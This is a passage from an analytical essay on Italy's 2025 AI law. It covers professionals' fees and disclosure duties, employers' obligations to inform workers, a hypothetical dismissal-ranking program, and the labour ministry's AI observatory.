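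Under article 49 of the decree, using AI "may" lead to an adjustment of fair pay, a protection that a 2023 law gives professionals who work for public bodies, banks and other large clients. The adjustment depends on the AI system's risk class. Ministries have twelve months from 23 October 2026 to update the official fee parameters, including those for public tenders in architecture and engineering. The decree sets no percentages and provides no automatic increase. As NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati* (2026) points out, only the decree's explanatory report mentions higher pay, on the ground that riskier systems demand more skill and supervision.

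The lawyers' representative body, the Organismo congressuale forense, wants the parameters to cover licences, cybersecurity, training and the time spent checking AI output. It fears that clients will use greater efficiency as an excuse to pay less. That fear is reasonable, but clients can also reasonably ask why a brief should cost more when it took six hours instead of thirty.

Risk class is a poor basis for raising a fee. The AI Act's high-risk category for justice covers systems intended for courts, so the program that drafted thirty-six pages for the lawyer would normally fall outside it. By the explanatory report's reasoning, she could not claim a higher fee, even though invented citations make her checking slow and necessary. The fee rule could still help clients, because a professional who charges more on the basis of a system's risk class will have to identify the system, and some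 of the model notices don't.

### A duty that EU law does not impose

In its summary of the law, *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the bar council of Sondrio tells members that under article 3(5) the law adds no obligations to the European ones. A paragraph later, it tells them that they must inform their clients. The council thus unintentionally illustrates an objection to the whole article. The two statements are compatible only because this duty, like the other sector rules, binds people rather than AI systems.

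In its November 2024 opinion on the government's bill, the European Commission objected to limits on AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, and it applied this criticism to the professions and the courts. The Senate later dropped the closed list of permitted uses in the courts, but the limit on professionals stayed. In *Intelligenza Artificiale*, an article for engineers and architects, Meo (2025) describes the decision to give professionals their own provision as peculiarly Italian.

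The Commission's objection is stronger against the rule limiting AI to support than against the disclosure duty, because only the limit stops anyone from selling or using a program. The duty to read the law in conformity with the AI Act is therefore another reason to measure prevalence by judgement. On that reading, a lawyer may use any lawful system for as many pages as she likes, provided that she exercises the professional judgement herself.

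The opposition complained that article 13 requires too little disclosure. In July 2025 seven Democratic Party senators, among them Basso and Camusso, tabled a motion asking for specific rules. Anyone performing professional functions would have to state "with meticulous completeness" which system they had used, how its makers had trained it and how it had been customised for the task. The print by the Senato della Repubblica shows that both chambers had already approved article 13 in identical terms, so the senators could no longer amend it at that stage. Their motion could at most commit the government politically, and article 13 became law without the detail they wanted.

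The senators were right that the article is vague, as the later disagreement over naming the tool confirmed. But to fix it, they asked for information that most professionals cannot know, because AI companies disclose only part of how they train their models. They also left out where the client's documents go. A lawyer can find that out from the provider's terms, and it matters more to a client with confidential information to protect.

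## AI at work: informing workers and the labour ministry observatory

Article 11 of Law 132/2025 requires AI at work to improve working conditions, protect workers' physical and mental health, and raise quality and productivity. Its use must be safe, reliable and transparent, and must not offend human dignity or breach the confidentiality of personal data. When employers use AI to manage staff, it must respect workers' inviolable rights and not discriminate by sex, age, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions, or personal, social and economic conditions. The list does not name disability or union membership, although "personal conditions" probably includes disability and older laws protect both.

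In the text printed by the Senato della Repubblica, AI or its use is the subject of most of these sentences. Article 11(3) provides that AI "guarantees" workers' rights, though only an employer can do that. The article names the employer once, in the duty to inform workers. The wording matters because the sector rules fall outside the limit in article 3(5) only where they bind people.

### What the employer has to disclose

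Article 11(2) requires employers, and clients who engage self-employed workers, to inform their workers about AI in the cases and manner set out in article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997. That article dates from 2022, and the government narrowed it in 2023. It covers "fully automated" decision-making or monitoring systems that provide information relevant to hiring, managing or dismissing workers, assigning their tasks, or supervising and evaluating them.

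The notice must explain what the system is for, how it works, which data and main parameters it uses, how accurate it is and whether it could discriminate. Workers can ask for more information and must get a written answer within thirty days. Union representatives receive the same information as workers. An employer who withholds the notice from more than ten workers risks a fine of 1,000 to 5,000 euros a month. The duty to give notice does not apply to systems protected by trade secrets.

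The word "fully", added in 2023, causes the most doubt. "Fully automated" more plausibly describes how a system produces information than who takes the final decision, because a system that merely provides information always leaves the decision to someone else. But an employer reluctant to give notice can still argue that none is due if a manager takes the final decision.

Article 11 does not resolve the doubt, because it adopts the older rule's cases as well as its procedure. It gives courts some principles for interpreting that rule, but gives workers hardly any new information. Article 13, which covers clients of the intellectual professions, is not restricted to those cases, so on paper a lawyer's client is entitled to hear about more of the office software than the lawyer's secretary is.

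### Software that ranks staff for dismissal

Suppose a parcel company with 200 warehouse workers wants to cut 20 jobs. A program scores everyone by the number of parcels they handle each month and gives the manager a list, lowest scores first. The law reserves certain decisions to doctors and judges, but Article 11 has no similar rule, so it does not require the manager or anyone else to decide on the dismissals.

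Other laws partly fill the gap, depending on what the manager does with the list.

| Use of the list | Notice under article 1-bis | Limits on automated decisions in data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sends the dismissal letters itself | Required | Apply | High-risk |
| The manager signs the first 20 names without checking | Disputed | Probably apply | High-risk |
| The manager examines each case and changes the list | Disputed | Probably do not apply | High-risk |

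In the middle row, a court could follow the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores and treat the ranking itself as the automated decision. Data protection law would then allow the ranking only on limited grounds, such as necessity for a contract. If the ground is a contract or the worker's consent, the worker can contest the result and demand that a person intervene, though this human review may come after the program has decided.

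The AI Act classes software used for decisions on promotion or dismissal as high-risk. Its exception for systems with little influence on a decision does not apply, because the software profiles individuals. The company must assign a competent overseer and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the software. A dismissed worker can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision. The European Commission has proposed postponing the company's high-risk duties.

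Ordinary Italian dismissal law protects the warehouse workers better than any of these rules. For a cut of this size, the company must first consult the unions. It must then choose whom to dismiss by criteria agreed with the unions or, without an agreement, by weighing family responsibilities, length of service and the needs of the business together. A list based only on parcel counts would fail the statutory test, whether a manager or a program drew it up. It could also discriminate against a woman who scored badly because she had just returned from maternity leave.

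These protections cover the grounds and procedure for dismissal, but not whether a person has to make the decision. The EU's platform work directive (2024/2831), which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end the contract or account of a platform worker, such as a food delivery rider. Parliament could have put the same requirement into article 11 for all workers. The employer could still have used the ranking, and the manager might still have followed it blindly, but the worker would have had a clear rule to cite in court.

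### Work in the 2026 decrees

The cabinet gave preliminary approval to the two implementing decrees on 10 June 2026. Teleborsa's *Decreto AI, via libera preliminare del Cdm* (2026) put work in the headline beside security and justice. After the meeting, the labour minister, Marina Calderone, spoke of a human-centred approach to decisions and employment relationships, according to Italpress' *IA, Calderone "Impostazione umanocentrica in decisioni e rapporti di lavoro"* (2026).

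The decrees' rules on training hours and fees concern professionals. Employees may gain more from the compensation rules in the draft of Decree 160, especially the presumption that a breach of the AI Act caused the harm. A worker could rely on this presumption if the parcel company had put an untrained person in charge of the ranking. It is uncertain how labour courts would combine these rules with the separate remedies for unfair dismissal.

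### Butti's "starting point" and the unions' answer

Butti told the Senate committees on 16 July 2025 that the bill was a starting point, and that work and welfare, including pensions, were among the subjects for later measures. Two months later, he left work out when he listed for Avvenire the fields for which the law provided a framework. Panorama's paraphrase linked the dignity of workers to the observatory, but that dignity appears in article 11. Under article 12, the observatory is to maximise the benefits of AI at work and contain its risks.

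CGIL, Italy's largest union, called article 11 a missed opportunity. Alfieri reported the union's objection that the article only restates existing duties to inform and could leave workers alone to face automation that affects their pace of work, evaluations and even careers. Alfieri added that the law created no new room for collective bargaining. In Alfieri's report, Butti answered the charge that the law was too generic but did not address the union's point.

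CGIL was right about the duty to inform, but "alone" goes too far, because the Workers' Statute of 1970 already requires a union agreement or the labour inspectorate's permission for equipment that lets an employer monitor staff remotely. But that law exempts the tools people use to do their jobs, and the parcel company would say that its scanners are such tools.

The government's answer to the unions relies on dialogue. The ministerial decree on the observatory lists the promotion of collective bargaining among its goals, and in November 2026 Calderone called for a joint effort by institutions, researchers, unions and employers. But promoting bargaining does not oblige a company to negotiate over its software, and CGIL had criticised the lack of such an obligation. In May 2026 CGIL (2026) also told Parliament that the platform-work rules in a new decree-law on employment were "partial" and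 full of gaps, and fell short of the EU directive on matters including the duty to inform.

In the Senate, critics of the bill's treatment of work included two former union leaders, Susanna Camusso of CGIL and Annamaria Furlan of its rival CISL, as well as Tino Magni of the Green and Left Alliance. Camusso's general complaint was that the bill contained too many delegations, but on employment the opposite criticism applies. None of the law's three delegations is devoted to it, so the later measures Butti had in mind had no deadline or guiding criteria. His supporters can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows which jobs AI will change and that Parliament should collect evidence before it legislates, though that defence depends on how well the observatory works.

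### A body of unpaid experts

Article 12 requires the observatory to define a strategy for AI at work, monitor AI's effects on the labour market, identify the sectors most affected, and promote training for workers and employers. The labour minister or a representative chairs it. A ministerial decree had to set its membership and working methods by 8 January 2026. Members receive no pay or expenses, and the ministry has to run the observatory with the staff and money it already has.

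The ministry met the deadline. Decree 173 of 15 December 2025 gave the observatory a chair, a steering committee, four technical committees, an ethics commission and a council of unions and employers' associations (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025). INAPP, a public institute for policy research, supports their work.

Appointing people took longer. On 27 February 2026 Calderone said she would sign the appointments the following Monday, according to Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026). A *Nota di sintesi* on the new body says that the minister chairs the observatory and Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian, heads the ethics commission, although the Prima Pagina News headline described Benanti as leading the observatory. Ministero del Lavoro's *D.M. N.51/2026* (2026) names thirty experts and four coordinators for the technical committees. The committee on working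 conditions and workers' rights, which also deals with high-risk systems, includes the labour law professors Arturo Maresca and Stefano Bellomo.

The steering committee sets the observatory's priorities and approves its main initiatives. Its members come mostly from ministries, including Butti's Department for Digital Transformation. Unions and employers have no seats on it. Their council gives opinions and makes proposals, which the technical committees must consider but need not follow. The National Council for Economics and Labour (CNEL), a constitutional advisory body that includes both unions and employers, had adopted its own proposals for the observatory in July 2025 (*Osservazioni e proposte in merito all’Osservatorio sull’adozione di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale*). Under the decree, CNEL's president is invited to the steering committee's meetings but is not a member.

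Two features of Decree 173 could weaken the evidence the observatory produces. The observatory must both promote the adoption of AI and monitor how far AI replaces workers, so a finding that AI is replacing many workers would undermine its own campaign. The steering committee also approves the technical committees' results if they are significant and consistent with its strategic line. If it finds the results unsatisfactory, it can set the experts quarterly targets, and those who miss them can lose their unpaid posts. A ministry could use these powers to suppress an unwelcome finding, though they may only be meant to keep busy people working. The decree also requires regular public reports on AI in Italy, which would make suppression harder.

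The observatory cannot inspect or fine the parcel company. The labour inspectorate has those powers and, under Decree 179, so do the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

### Guidelines, dashboards and a strategy

The ministry adopted guidelines on AI at work before the observatory had any members. In Decree 180 of 17 December 2025, the Ministero del Lavoro (2025) said the guidelines were meant to promote informed adoption that protects workers' rights, and made the observatory responsible for updating them. A public consultation on the guidelines drew 70 questionnaire responses, according to ParteciPA's *Linee guida per l’implementazione dell’intelligenza artificiale nel mondo del lavoro*. Respondents praised the attention to human supervision and to transparency in automated decisions. Such guidelines advise employers, so they cannot reserve a decision for a human, which article 11 does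 not do either.

The observatory presented its preliminary results in Rome on 5 November 2026. The experts focused on skills, especially small-firm managers' ability to find useful applications, redesign work around them and check the results. They also discussed how AI might affect young people's first jobs and the need to keep humans supervising decisions that affect people. TG Toscana's *IA e lavoro* (2026) notes that these opinions did not bind the future strategy.

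At the same meeting the observatory presented SIO, a portal that gathers its data, studies and expert contributions. INAPP and the public agency Sviluppo Lavoro Italia showed two dashboards that link each occupation's exposure to AI with the skills employers ask for in job advertisements and the number of new employment contracts.

A month later, about fourteen months after the law took effect, the steering committee approved updated guidelines and a 2027-2029 strategy for AI at work. Italpress reported the approval on 6 December in *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026).

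### What the observatory has to measure

The national statistics institute, ISTAT, found that 16.4% of Italian companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, double the 8.2% of the year before. The survey leaves out smaller firms, which make up most Italian businesses. It also counts companies that use AI to translate emails in the same way as those that use it to choose whom to dismiss.

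Effects on jobs are harder to measure. If accounting firms sign fewer contracts with junior staff next year, the dashboards will show a fall in an exposed occupation. The cause could be AI, a weak economy or a change in tax rules. TG Toscana reports that the dashboards do not automatically attribute such changes to AI, which is the right caution. To isolate AI's effect, the observatory would have to compare similar firms that did and did not adopt AI, so it would need to know what each firm uses. An occupation's exposure only indicates what AI could do there. INAPP researchers Brunetti and Ricci (2026) point out in their presentation *Tecnologie IA, imprese e domanda di lavoro* that AI can either support or replace decision-making, and a count of contracts does not distinguish between the two.

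Figures on new contracts also leave out people who keep their jobs. When a program starts setting a warehouse worker's pace, the worker doesn't sign a new contract, so the change CGIL feared most would not appear in those figures. The notices employers must issue under article 1-bis could help, because the labour ministry is entitled to request them. Collecting them would give the observatory a record of which systems manage Italian workers, at least where employers accept that the duty applies.

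### No seat for the labour minister

The Chamber amended the law to include a committee of ministers that coordinates public policy toward the institutions and foundations working on AI. Its members include the ministers for the economy, business, universities, health and public administration, as well as whoever is responsible for innovation, currently Butti. Parliament rejected an amendment to add the labour minister.

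There is a case for leaving the labour minister off the committee, since it mainly oversees research and innovation bodies and can invite anyone with an interest in the matter under discussion, and she has her own observatory. But the committee also coordinates those bodies' training in digital and AI skills, which overlaps with the observatory's work. Article 19 doesn't list her among the ministers to consult on the national AI strategy either, although it lists those for business, universities and defence. She has no seat on Butti's committee, even though his department has one on her steering committee. If the observatory finds that AI is closing off entry-level office jobs, she will have to ask the committee to change the training those bodies offer.
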